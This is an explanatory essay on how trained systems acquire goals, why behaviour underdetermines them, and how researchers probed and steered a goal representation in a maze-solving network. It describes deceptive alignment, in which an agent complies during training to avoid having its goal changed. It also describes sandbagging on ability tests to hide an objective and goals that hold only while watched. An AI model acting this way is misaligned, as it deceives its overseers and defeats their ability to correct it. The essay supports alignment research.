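# How understanding a trained system's goals could help people control and align it

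## What it means for a trained system to pursue a goal, and why people want to understand it

Developers of machine-learning systems train a program rather than write its behaviour line by line. They choose an objective, usually a number that measures how well the program is doing, and run an algorithm that adjusts the program's internal parameters, called weights, until the number is good. The result is a neural network, whose thousands to billions of weights turn an input, such as a picture or a sentence, into an output, such as a move or a word. After training, the network runs on its weights alone and no longer uses the objective. Nobody wrote down what the trained network aims at, if it aims at anything, so people have to find out.

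Interpretability, the study of what a trained network represents and computes internally, appeals to people partly because it could improve safety. If people could find a network's goals in its inner workings, they could predict what it will do in untested situations and change any goals that turn out to be wrong.

### Set goals and learned goals

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a network to steer a cartoon mouse through mazes. They used reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions and the training algorithm makes the rewarded ones more likely. The network received a reward when the mouse reached a piece of cheese. Each maze was new, so the network couldn't succeed by memorising a route, but the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training. When the researchers later placed the cheese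 at random, the mouse still navigated competently, but it ignored the cheese and went to the upper right corner.

The set goal, which people gave the system through its reward, was to reach the cheese, but the learned goal, the outcome its trained behaviour aims at, was to reach the corner. In training, reaching one always meant reaching the other, so the reward could not favour either goal. Researchers call this failure goal misgeneralisation, in which the skill carries over to new situations but the intended goal does not. A network can also learn more than one goal. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined a similar network, trained with cheese anywhere in the top-right five-by-five block of squares, and found that it went to the corner in some mazes and to the cheese in others.

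Talk of a program "aiming" at something can sound like a figure of speech. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a working test: an observer may credit a system with a goal when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned the test into a number. Their example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right, at even odds, that moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. They build a family of imaginary cheese-seekers of every level of competence, each as random as its competence allows, and pick the one that best predicts the real mouse. The score is then

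goal-directedness = (average log-probability that the best cheese-seeking model gives to the mouse's moves) − (average log-probability that a coin flip gives to them).

For this mouse, the best model also moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, so its score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a two-way choice, and a mouse that moves at random scores zero. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because any systematic relation to the cheese, in either direction, raises the score.

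So goal-directedness comes in degrees and is always relative to some candidate goal. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, measure it differently. They compare how likely a given way of acting is under a sampling process that favours goal-directed behaviour with how likely it is under one that favours it less. MacDermott and colleagues' score depends only on behaviour, so a long enough list of memorised responses could get the maximum score.

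### Learned optimisation

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) is the main source of the worry that a network might contain a goal in a stronger sense than being predictable. The paper distinguishes what a system is optimised for from what it optimises. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle because a designer searched for a shape that would do so, but the cap itself does not search for anything. The paper defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. Whether a system does this depends on its internal structure and cannot be determined from its behaviour, so the mouse that heads for the corner may or may not be running such a search.

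A training algorithm is an optimiser because it searches for good weights. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that the weights it finds might sometimes implement another optimiser. They call the training algorithm the base optimiser, and its base objective is the set goal. They call a network that itself searches a mesa-optimiser, and its mesa-objective is a learned goal that it actively uses to choose among options. The inner alignment problem is to close the gap between the two objectives. The older, outer alignment problem is to choose a base objective that captures what the programmers intended.

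Why would training produce a second optimiser that nobody asked for? Their answer is a deliberately crude model. Suppose that training can supply a total amount P of optimisation, and that the network will face N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. Training can spend everything on tuning the network for each kind, or spend part of it, f(x), on building a network that performs an amount x of search for itself whenever it runs. Each situation then receives

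(P − f(x)) / N + x.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that P is 1,000 and that building a network capable of 10 units of search uses 500. With 10 kinds of situation, pure tuning gives each kind 100 units, while the searching network gives each 50 + 10 = 60. With 1,000 kinds, pure tuning gives each 1 unit and the searching network gives each 10.5. Learning to search therefore becomes more useful as the world becomes more varied. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions, which is fair, because it leaves open whether ordinary training can reach such a network by small adjustments.

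Hubinger and colleagues expect the two objectives to differ because training scores outputs and does not measure the mesa-objective directly. If a button always turns on a lamp after ten seconds, and nothing else turns it on, a system that maximises button presses and a system that maximises lamplight will press the button equally often and get the same score. They also compare training to evolution, which selected humans for reproduction but produced creatures that care about food and company and sometimes decide to have no children. They do not expect this analogy to hold up under close scrutiny.

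The most troubling case in the paper is deceptive alignment. In one example, an agent runs through a small grid five times. Training is meant to make it reach corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible across all five runs. Only the first two runs count as training, and if the agent visits B during either of them, its goal is changed to A from then on. An agent that knows all this does best by going to A twice to avoid correction, then to B three times. If it went to B at the start, it would reach B only once. For this to happen, the agent must have an objective that extends across training updates, some model of the training process, and an expectation that the threat of modification will end. These conditions are demanding, and the paper leaves open how likely they are.

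In 2019 this was all hypothesis. Hubinger and colleagues wrote that existing systems certainly did not produce dangerous mesa-optimisers, and that nobody had a general, precise definition of an optimiser or transparency methods good enough to check for one. They added in a footnote that search might be neither necessary nor sufficient for a coherent objective. Researchers later ran relevant experiments on game-playing networks and language models. The cheese maze experiment implemented a suggestion by Hubinger.

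### Forms a goal can take

Anyone looking for a goal inside a network needs some idea of what it might look like there. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) borrows a distinction from linguistics between a goal's syntax and its semantics. The syntax is the form of the goal's representation and the rules for combining it with others. The semantics is what the goal means, which in the paper's main example is an ordering of ways of behaving from better to worse.

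The simplest form of goal is a target state, a condition that the world either meets or does not, such as the mouse being on the cheese square. A reward function assigns a number to each experience, and the goal is to accumulate as much reward as possible over time. A rule such as "reach the cheese and never cross the wet floor" can constrain the whole course of events. Rules can be written in, for example, temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always" and "until". Abel and Ho also list goals written as small programs that compute rewards.

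These forms differ in what they can express. For example, a mouse that passes the same two junctions whichever way it turns might follow the rule "turn the same way at both". Left-left and right-right obey the rule, while left-right and right-left break it. A reward that depends only on the current junction and the turn taken there cannot rank both obedient routes above both disobedient ones. Each pair of routes includes every possible turn at each junction once, so the two pairs earn the same total reward. Abel and Ho review a 2021 theorem that establishes this kind of limit for finite decision problems in general.

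The same goal can also take different forms. "Eat out less" and "cook at home more" lead to roughly the same behavior, though the second is easier to plan with. Similarly, two networks that behave alike may store their goals in very different forms, so a researcher who looks only for a target location will miss a goal stored as a rule.

Abel and Ho describe a test that psychologists use to tell a goal from a habit. The psychologists train a rat to find water in a maze, then move the water. If the rat stops going to the old place, that is evidence that it represents the water as its goal. The cheese-maze mouse fails this test for cheese. But a fixed habit of movement would not have got it through mazes it had never seen, so the corner is still a good candidate for its goal.

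### Control and value alignment

If the mouse had learned to go to the cheese, its learned goal would have matched the goal people set for it. But a system with matching goals can still fall short of what people care about. For example, a cleaning robot that learns exactly the goal of a dust-free floor may sweep up an earring. Value alignment means making a system pursue what people value, including what they forgot to specify.

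Control is people's ability to predict, redirect, correct or stop a system. Mini and colleagues overwrote a single number inside their maze network as it ran, and the mouse often headed for a spot they had chosen. The edit did nothing to make the network favour what its owners value, and someone with worse intentions could have used it too. Mini and colleagues present the experiment as evidence about how networks represent goals, but it is also a clear example of partial control without alignment. A system could conceivably be aligned without being controlled, if it pursued exactly what people value but nobody could stop it.

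The distinction matters because control may be achievable sooner. The ability to stop and correct a system gives people some protection against mistakes about its goals, which they would otherwise have to get right the first time. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, AI systems might operate outside anyone's control if they became able to evade oversight and carry out long-term plans.

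### Tools for looking inside

An activation is a number that a network computes while it processes an input. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations change with every input. One layer about halfway through the maze network produces 32,768 activations for each view of the maze.

A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train to read information, such as the position of the cheese, from a network's activations. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) used probes to recover a language model's location and that of its target as the model moved through a grid. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not whether the network uses it.

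Researchers can address that gap with causal interventions, in which they change some activations or weights and watch whether the behaviour changes. A blunt method is to delete activations, for example by setting them to zero. A finer one is to run the network on a second input and copy some activations from that run into the first. If the copied activations come from a maze with cheese on the left, and the mouse now turns left, they probably carry information about the cheese's position that the network uses to choose a direction.

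Researchers also use this access to steer the network, which means adding to its activations or overwriting them to push its behaviour in a chosen direction without retraining it. They often calculate what to add by subtracting the activations on one input from those on another, for example the activations on a maze without cheese from those on the same maze with cheese.

Single activations can be hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to reconstruct the first network's activations from a large set of features, with only a few active at once. Researchers label a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it, but the label is a guess until an intervention confirms it.

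### The argument, premise by premise

With these tools in hand, the case for understanding goals as a route to control runs as follows.

1. The learned goal has some identifiable form inside the network.
2. People can find that form.
3. What they find predicts how the system will behave in new situations.
4. Changing it changes the behaviour as people intended.
5. Therefore people can correct the system before harm is done.

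Researchers can use probes and sparse autoencoders to investigate the second premise, causal interventions to test whether a finding is genuine, and steering to test the fourth premise most directly. The third premise is the main reason for this work. Mini and colleagues studied the maze network because understanding a system's goals should help to predict its behaviour in unfamiliar settings, and Sourbut (2022), in *Breaking Down Goal-Directed Behaviour*, gives much the same reason for analysing goals. We would learn nothing new from a description of a goal that fitted only the situations already observed.

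The premises do not quite support the conclusion, because finding a problem "before harm is done" also requires that somebody looks in time and that the system does not succeed in hiding it. Hubinger and colleagues raised the second point when they considered selecting networks by their internals. They noted that the inspector might have to be better at finding problems than the network is at hiding them.

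In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) dispute the argument's basic premise. They say a goal may have no distinctive internal form, because different mechanisms, even within one system, can produce pursuit of the same goal. A goal may also lie partly outside the system. A mouse that searches for something yellow is searching for cheese only because cheese is the yellow thing in its surroundings. Goals can also be described in endlessly finer detail, such as whether the mouse is after this cheese or any cheese, now or later, and all of it or just the protein. They cite a study of mouse brains in which cells tracked progress through a task without needing an explicit representation of the task's goal.

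They also trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks, and then trained another classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is evidence against a universal signature for a given goal. It is much weaker evidence against the work described above, which mostly reads activations, and does so within a single network whose behaviour researchers can test at the same time. The problem of grain is harder to dismiss, but correcting a system may not require the one true description of its goal. A description that distinguished the cheese from the corner would have been enough to catch the mouse's error.

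Rajcic and Søgaard would rather place systems in realistic simulations and watch how goal-directed behaviour emerges, without first deciding what any goal is. They concede that people will use these systems in ways that today's simulations do not cover. Their proposal also relies on behaviour alone to detect goal-directedness.

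## Why behaviour alone does not show which goal a system has

How much an observer can learn about a goal by watching depends on whether the rival goals ever lead to different behaviour. Take the mouse in the cheese maze and two hypotheses about it, "seeks cheese" and "seeks the corner", each with a probability of 50%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives

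new odds of corner against cheese = old odds × (chance that a corner-seeker takes the observed route ÷ chance that a cheese-seeker takes it).

In training the cheese is always in the corner, so the mouse would take the same route under both hypotheses and the fraction is 1. Multiplying the odds by 1 doesn't change them, so each hypothesis stays at 50% even after a thousand training mazes. Suppose the cheese is then moved, and that a corner-seeker would still go to the corner with probability 0.9 and a cheese-seeker with probability 0.1. If the mouse goes to the corner, the odds become 9 to 1 and the probability of the corner hypothesis rises to 90%. A second maze with the same result would raise it to about 99%.

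So one well-chosen maze can be more informative than any number of badly chosen ones, but somebody has to think of it. The 90% figure also depends on there being only two hypotheses. A mouse that likes going up and to the right but doesn't care about corners would take much the same routes as the corner-seeker.

### Goal misgeneralisation in simple games

Langosco and colleagues found this ambiguity in several games in 2021. In CoinRun, a platform game, the agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. This behaviour fitted both "move right" and "go to the wall", but further experiments favoured "move right". The training method also used a second component, called a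 critic, which estimates future reward. The critic had learned to value a location, so the two components had learned different substitutes for the coin.

In another variant, an agent earned rewards for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, leaving out cases where the red line was in the way. Whether that counts as an error depends on whether the designers cared about colour or shape, and the training reward was the same for either goal. In a third game, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. After training where keys were scarce, it was placed where they were plentiful, and it routinely collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, though the extra keys were useless.

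To distinguish goal misgeneralisation from incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compare how probable a system's behaviour is if it is an agent pursuing some reward and if it is a "device" following a fixed rule. They average each probability over many candidate rewards or rules. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the system earns little reward in the new setting and its behaviour is more probable under the agent explanation. They expect this when training is varied enough to teach a robust skill and some easier goal correlates with the intended one. Most real problems meet both conditions, though meeting them doesn't guarantee the failure.

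More varied training helps agents learn the intended goal. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, the agent went for misplaced coins much more often. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) spread the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level, and the resulting agent pursued coins anywhere. Variation helped less in the maze. Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position within a region near the corner, but the mouse kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, even though its training had included evidence against the corner. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a version of this maze to study a training method that aims to keep the worst shortfall from the best possible reward small. An agent that seeks the corner has such a shortfall when the cheese is elsewhere.

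### Inferring a reward from good behaviour

Researchers had studied the general problem long before these experiments, under the name of inverse reinforcement learning, which works back from behaviour to the reward behind it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the whole set of rewards under which a given policy, meaning a rule that picks an action in each state, is the best possible. The policy π is optimal exactly when, for every action a and in every state,

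(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Here R lists the reward for each state, P_π and P_a hold the probabilities of moving from one state to another under the policy and under action a, I is the identity matrix, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The term (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the expected total reward from each state onwards under the policy. The inequality compares the states the policy leads to with the states a would lead to, and requires that departing from the policy once to take a never increases the expected total reward.

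If every reward is zero, all policies earn the same total reward, so any behaviour is optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to the field, rightly calls such solutions "silly", but no behaviour rules them out. Early methods got round this by choosing the reward under which the observed policy beats its alternatives by the widest margin. That preference is sensible, but it is an assumption the observer adds to the data.

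In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) asked how far experiments could reduce the ambiguity about a system's reward. They argue that some of this ambiguity is superficial. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same choices as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because they differ only in units and starting point. They set such cases aside, along with a reward of zero in every state, which fits any behaviour. The remaining ambiguity, which they call experimental unidentifiability, arises when two rewards produce the same behaviour in the environment observed but would produce different behaviour in another.

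They prove that an observer can eliminate this remainder with a small, logarithmic number of environments. For example, an observer could build a maze in which one turn always leads to square B, where the run ends, and the other leads to the agent's favourite square with probability p and otherwise to its least favourite. The agent's choice shows whether it values B at more or less than p, on a scale from 0 for its least favourite square to 1 for its favourite. If the observer sets p at the midpoint of the range in which B's value could lie, each maze halves that range, and ten mazes narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width.

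The theorem has demanding conditions. It assumes that the agent behaves optimally in every environment and keeps the same reward throughout, and that the observer can impose any rules of movement on a known set of states. Amin and Singh show that when the observer can only choose from a fixed set of environments, picking the most informative one each time comes close to the best selection. However, that set may not contain the environment that matters. A developer can rebuild a cheese maze at will, but it is much harder to stage every situation that a deployed language model may meet.

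### When the agent may be irrational

Optimality is the condition a neural network is least likely to meet, and without it the problem gets much worse. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) split an agent into a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy, p(R).

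For any reward whatever, some planner produces the observed policy. Take a mouse that reliably reaches the cheese. It may want cheese and plan well, or it may want to avoid cheese and plan perversely, always doing what serves its goal worst. To make this exact, define the opposite planner −p as the one that treats any reward as planner p would treat its negative. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R),

and the two agents make every move alike. More mazes can't separate them, because the equality holds in every maze.

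Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not solve this problem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. The perverse mouse is hardly more complex than the sensible one, since it needs only two extra minus signs. Other absurd explanations are even simpler. For example, an agent that chooses greedily and gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever it in fact does takes little more to describe than the behaviour itself. A realistic account of an agent with particular desires and biases is longer. These results are partly informal, because program length depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the right answer was shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", which are prior commitments about what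 counts as a reasonable reward or mistake, and that observation can't supply them.

Armstrong and Mindermann were writing about machines that infer what humans want and then act on it, where a reward with the wrong sign would be a disaster. Someone who only wants to forecast the mouse's next move doesn't need to choose between the two explanations, because both lead to the same forecast. The choice matters when somebody changes the system. If further training improves the planner but leaves the reward alone, the sensible mouse gets better at reaching cheese, while the perverse one, now planning properly, starts to avoid it.

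### Predicting behaviour in new conditions

Even an observer who knew an agent's exact goal, and knew that the agent was rational, might fail to predict its actions, because they also depend on its beliefs. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how large this uncertainty is in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They assume that the agent acts as if guided by a model of cause and effect, that it picks the best decision according to that model, and that the model is correct about the effects of the agent's decisions in the training environment.

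Their example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1 to make as many patients healthy as possible. In training, 40% of patients have blood pressure at a certain level. Treatment 1 leaves all of them healthy, and treatment 0 leaves half of them healthy. A hospital wants to use the system for patients who also take a second drug, which puts all these patients' blood pressure at that level. Which treatment will the AI choose?

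Training provides no evidence about how the other 60% of patients would fare with their blood pressure changed. The AI may therefore expect anywhere from 40% to 100% of patients to be healthy under treatment 1, and from 20% to 80% under treatment 0. So it may estimate that treatment 1 is anywhere from 40 percentage points worse to 80 points better. Bellot and colleagues construct two models that agree perfectly on the training data. In the first, treatment 1 succeeds in 80% of the new cases and treatment 0 in 20%. In the second, treatment 1 succeeds in 40% and treatment 0 in 80%. A rational AI could hold either model, and would choose treatment 1 under the first and treatment 0 under the second.

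The uncertainty shrinks when more of the training cases already matched the new condition. If 90% of the training patients had that level of blood pressure, with the same results, the effect of the new condition would be unknown for only the other 10%. Treatment 1 would then lead by at least 0.35, and an observer could rule out treatment 0. Observing the agent in several environments also narrows the range. But if the agent learns that something about a variable has changed and nobody can specify how, Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer cannot use past behaviour to rule out any decision.

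All of this assumes that the AI pursues the measure of health that the observer records. Suppose instead that it pursues a measure of its own, which agrees at least 90% of the time when the recorded one indicates health. The range for treatment 1's advantage then widens to between −0.64 and +0.82. If nobody knows how the two measures are related, the range is −1 to +1, so the AI's behaviour gives no information about the advantage. Goal misgeneralisation thus adds to an uncertainty that was already there. These limits apply to what can be inferred from behaviour with certainty, and an observer with reasonable guesses about the AI's beliefs could often infer more. But a safety guarantee can't rest on guesses, and Bellot and colleagues take their results as support for working out what world models AI systems have.

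### Measuring goal-directedness from behaviour

MacDermott and colleagues' score illustrates some of these difficulties. It compares a system's actions with those of hypothetical agents pursuing a given goal. When the system makes several decisions, the score adds up the evidence from each.

Suppose a mouse always turns right at a single junction. In training, both the cheese and the corner are on the right, so the mouse scores the maximum of 0.69 for each goal. If the cheese is instead on the left half the time, the corner score stays at 0.69, but the cheese score falls to zero because the cheese-seeker that best predicts this mouse is one so incompetent that it chooses at random. The measure distinguishes the two goals only in environments where pursuing them requires different behaviour.

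MacDermott and colleagues also search for the best-fitting goal when no one has proposed a candidate. They tested this on a small windy grid with a cliff along one edge, using policies that were optimal for reaching any square in a goal region. As they enlarged the region from one square to four, the score for the true goal fell, because reaching a larger target is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because the optimal policy heads for the nearest squares in the region and so looks like it is determined to reach only those. A narrower goal that nobody had set therefore fit the policy's behaviour better than the true goal, even though the policy did exactly what its designers asked.

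The score also depends on which goals the observer considers. If the list of goals is flexible enough, any system that acts without randomness counts as maximally directed towards performing its own actions, which is uninformative. If the list omits the system's real goal, the score may be misleadingly low. Rajcic and Søgaard add that the measure treats the agent as alone in its world. If a second mouse in the maze is competing for the same cheese, the first mouse may move away from the cheese because it is bluffing or because it has a poor sense of smell, and its rival has to guess which.

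A low score can also mean that a system is trying and failing. Arghal and colleagues point out that consistent failure may reflect a lack of ability, which makes ability a confounder in any purely behavioural test. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to take ability out of the calculation:

goal-directedness = (actual result − result of random choices) ÷ (result the model could get by using its abilities fully − result of random choices).

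Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices would give an average height of 15 cm, and the model measures blocks well enough that it should average 18 cm. If its towers average 17 cm, it scores (17 − 15) ÷ (18 − 15), or about 0.67. A model that measures blocks poorly would still score 1 if it made full use of the skill it has.

Everitt and colleagues estimated models' abilities by testing each part of a task separately. In one test, a model had to report a block's height and could measure it as often as it liked, with a random error each time. They used the errors in its reports to simulate how well it would build towers if it measured equally carefully. In spring 2025 they tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, all now several generations old. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, meaning they did worse on the whole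 task than their estimated abilities allowed. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each one only once and built a poor tower. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but did not close the gap between its performance and its estimated ability.

The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the score measures something stable about them. But it measures only how committed a model is to the goal in the prompt. A model trained to keep its answers short may take too few measurements because it is pursuing brevity, and that would look like a lack of goal-directedness. The method also relies on the separate tests of ability being accurate. If a model underperformed on them to conceal an objective, it would seem less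 able than it was, and so more committed to its task.

### Whether looking inside escapes the problem

MacDermott and colleagues suggest that methods which examine a network's internals could have an advantage. If researchers could work out the algorithm a network has learned, they might see which variables its goal concerns, and their findings might still hold when conditions change. Bellot and colleagues' bounds are wide precisely because the observer can't see the agent's model of the world, which is another reason to try examining internals.

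Rajcic and Søgaard reply that methods that examine a system's internals have the same problem. A goal can be written as a list of conditions, p₁ to pₙ, and adding one more condition, pₙ₊₁, makes a different goal. For example, winning a tennis match becomes winning it in under an hour. If a player won every observed match in under an hour, the player's behaviour fits both goals and doesn't show which one the player had. Researchers have to train a probe on examples, and if every example fits both goals, the probe can't distinguish them either. A probe trained to report the position of the cheese, using only mazes with the cheese in the corner, would get a perfect score by always reporting the corner, which is the same mistake the network made.

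Asking whether a mouse's goal is to reach any cheese or only mozzarella sounds pedantic, but an extra condition in a goal can be important. For example, every run in which somebody observes the mouse reaching the cheese fits both "reach the cheese" and "reach the cheese while somebody is watching".

Researchers can train a probe on examples that separate the cheese from the corner, even if the network's training never did. Such examples help behavioural tests just as much, but access to the internals also allows an experiment that no maze can provide. Researchers can leave the picture of the maze unchanged and overwrite the activations that seem to carry the position of the cheese. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this would change a cheese-seeking mouse's route 80% of the time and a corner-seeking mouse's route 10% of the time. If the route stays the same, the odds shift towards the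 corner by a factor of 0.9 ÷ 0.2, or 4.5, and the probability that the mouse seeks the corner rises from 50% to about 82%. This works even in a training maze, where watching the mouse gave no information about which goal it had. But it depends on having found the right activations. Overwriting irrelevant ones would not change either kind of mouse's route, so an unchanged route would not be evidence for either goal.

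If two goals agree in every situation the system could ever meet, the difference between them affects nobody. If they disagree somewhere, there is a situation that would tell them apart. The problem then becomes a practical search for the differences that could do harm, rather than a philosophical puzzle about what the goal really is. The search is still hard, because the list of possible extra conditions is endless and some, such as the absence of any observer, are difficult to stage.

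Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using measures of goal-directedness as practical tools, provided that researchers state their modelling assumptions and keep to suitable settings, but they reject the claim that such a measure reveals an objective property of the system. Researchers can do without that claim if they have a list of hypotheses that includes the corner, and evidence that distinguishes between them. The objection does rule out finding a network's goal by examining its internals without any hypotheses. A good list must also allow for mixtures of goals, since the maze network whose internals Mini and colleagues studied pursued both goals.

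## Finding a goal inside a maze-solving network and moving it

In 2023, Mini and colleagues looked inside one of the maze networks for evidence of two possible goals, the cheese and the top-right corner. As far as they knew, nobody had previously pinpointed a goal representation in a trained policy network. Langosco and colleagues had trained fifteen such networks, the first with the cheese always in the top-right square, the second with the cheese anywhere in the top-right 2×2 block, and so on up to 15×15. Mini and colleagues mainly studied the fifth.

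This network has 3.5 million weights and 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. It receives the whole maze as a 64 by 64 pixel image, has no memory of earlier moves, and outputs a probability for each of five actions (the four directions and staying put). It was trained on 100,000 generated mazes over 200 million moves, with a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese. The mouse always starts at the bottom left. The mazes have no loops, so only one direct route connects any two squares, and an observer can easily tell which destination a turn leads to.

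### Predicting which way the mouse will turn

When the cheese is away from the corner, the routes to the cheese and to the corner often start out the same and then split at what Mini and colleagues call the decision square. They ran the network in 10,000 mazes and discarded those with no decision square or with cheese in the top-right 5×5 block, which left 5,239. Always predicting that the network would go to the cheese would have been right in 71.4% of these.

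They then fitted a logistic regression, a formula that estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, to predict whether the mouse would go for the cheese. It used three distances: the straight line from the cheese to the top-right corner, the straight line from the decision square to the cheese, and the number of steps from that square to the cheese. The mouse was less likely to go for the cheese as each distance grew. On mazes held back from the fitting, the formula was right 82.4% of the time, cutting errors by more than a third. So the network's choice depends on the maze, although these three distances don't fully predict it.

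It is surprising that the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese matters, since an efficient cheese-seeker would consider only walking distance. Mini and colleagues infer that seeing cheese nearby activates the pursuit of it. Their evidence for this effect is weaker than for the other two, because the two distances are strongly correlated and, in four of the thirteen networks they compared, straight-line distance had no effect or the opposite one.

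### Channels that follow the cheese

The layer halfway through the network has 32,768 activations, arranged in 128 grids of 16 by 16, called channels. Each position in a grid corresponds roughly to a place in the maze. Mini and colleagues looked at pictures of the channels for mazes with the cheese in different places, and found eleven channels whose pattern moved with the cheese. Channel 55, for example, has positive values where the cheese is and mostly negative values elsewhere.

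The eleven channels might track the cheese without affecting what the mouse does. To test this, the researchers replaced the values in those channels with values from a different maze. If the channels matter only because they carry the cheese's position, the swap should redirect the mouse when the cheese is in a different place in the two mazes, and make no difference when it is in the same place. Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

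That 11% should have been close to zero, so the channels must also carry something other than the cheese's position. A second test, on 30 mazes, measured the average change in the action probabilities over every open square:

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

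The cheese's position makes a difference only in the first row, as predicted, but the difference is small. Mini and colleagues admit the results are somewhat weaker than they would expect if their hypothesis were entirely accurate. They suggest they may have picked channels that influence behaviour unusually strongly in general. An average over all squares can also hide a large change at the few squares where the mouse has a real choice.

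### Moving the mouse with one number

If the later layers use channel 55 to locate the cheese, putting a false location in the channel should send the mouse to the wrong place. Mini and colleagues chose a spot in the maze, set the single activation at the matching position in the channel to +5.5, and let the rest of the network run as usual. The mouse often went to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They had tuned the value by hand on one maze, and it is far higher than the channel's normal value for cheese, which is about 0.6.

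To measure how well this works, they took the direct route from the start to a target square and combined the probabilities that the network gives to each correct move along it:

normalised path probability = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t),

where t is the number of moves. This is a geometric mean. If a route has four moves with probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, their product is about 0.07 and its fourth root is 0.52. Taking the root stops long routes from scoring badly just because they are long.

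In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, with the cheese removed, editing channel 55 gave an average of 0.647 over all possible targets. Making a smaller edit, of +1.0, in all eleven channels raised this to 0.695. The gain looks trivial, but the measure is per move. If every move on a ten-move route had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would complete the route without a mistake 1.3% of the time, and at 0.695 it would do so 2.6% of the time. These figures also show that a score of 0.7 doesn't mean that the mouse arrives seven times in ten. (It can arrive after a wrong turn, which the measure ignores.)

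Success depended heavily on where the target was. When Mini and colleagues edited seven of the more effective channels, the score was about 0.9 for squares on the route from the start to the top-right corner, but below 0.3 for squares 25 steps off that route. The edit still made the mouse more likely to reach every target. However, the mouse already tends to travel towards the top right, so steering it to a target on that route requires a much smaller change in its behaviour.

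Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. The network must therefore also represent the cheese outside the eleven channels. Even real cheese doesn't always attract this mouse, so an edit that imitated cheese perfectly would sometimes fail too.

### Adding and subtracting activations

Mini and colleagues also steered the network with whole patterns of activations. They compared its activations on the same maze with and without cheese, with the mouse at the start both times, and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector at every step made the mouse mostly ignore the cheese. At the decision squares of 100 mazes, the median probability of turning towards the cheese fell from 0.81 to 0.03. Using random numbers of a similar size instead made the mouse move incoherently.

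The researchers made a top-right vector in a similar way, by comparing a maze with a copy in which a corridor reached further up into the top-right corner. Adding this vector made the mouse more likely to go to that corner. Turner, who supervised the project, found that the vector from one maze often worked in another, though one from a small maze drew the mouse to the middle of a larger maze. The mouse's behaviour was still roughly reasonable when the vector was added at ten times the normal strength, but it stopped making sense at twenty times. Subtracting the cheese vector while adding the top-right vector produced both effects, which surprised the researchers because they had expected the two to interfere with each other.

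Reversing these operations did almost nothing. Adding the cheese vector didn't make the mouse seek the cheese more, and subtracting the top-right vector didn't make it seek the corner less. Turner wrote that he wished he knew why. This matters because the reversed operations, had they worked, would have corrected the network's original fault, which was going to the corner when it should have gone to the cheese. The two operations that did work make that fault worse.

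The method works on more than one network. Before trying it on the fourteen others, Turner gave an 80% chance that the cheese vector would clearly work on at least seven. It worked on all those that ever went out of their way for cheese, although the result was ambiguous for the network trained on the 2×2 block.

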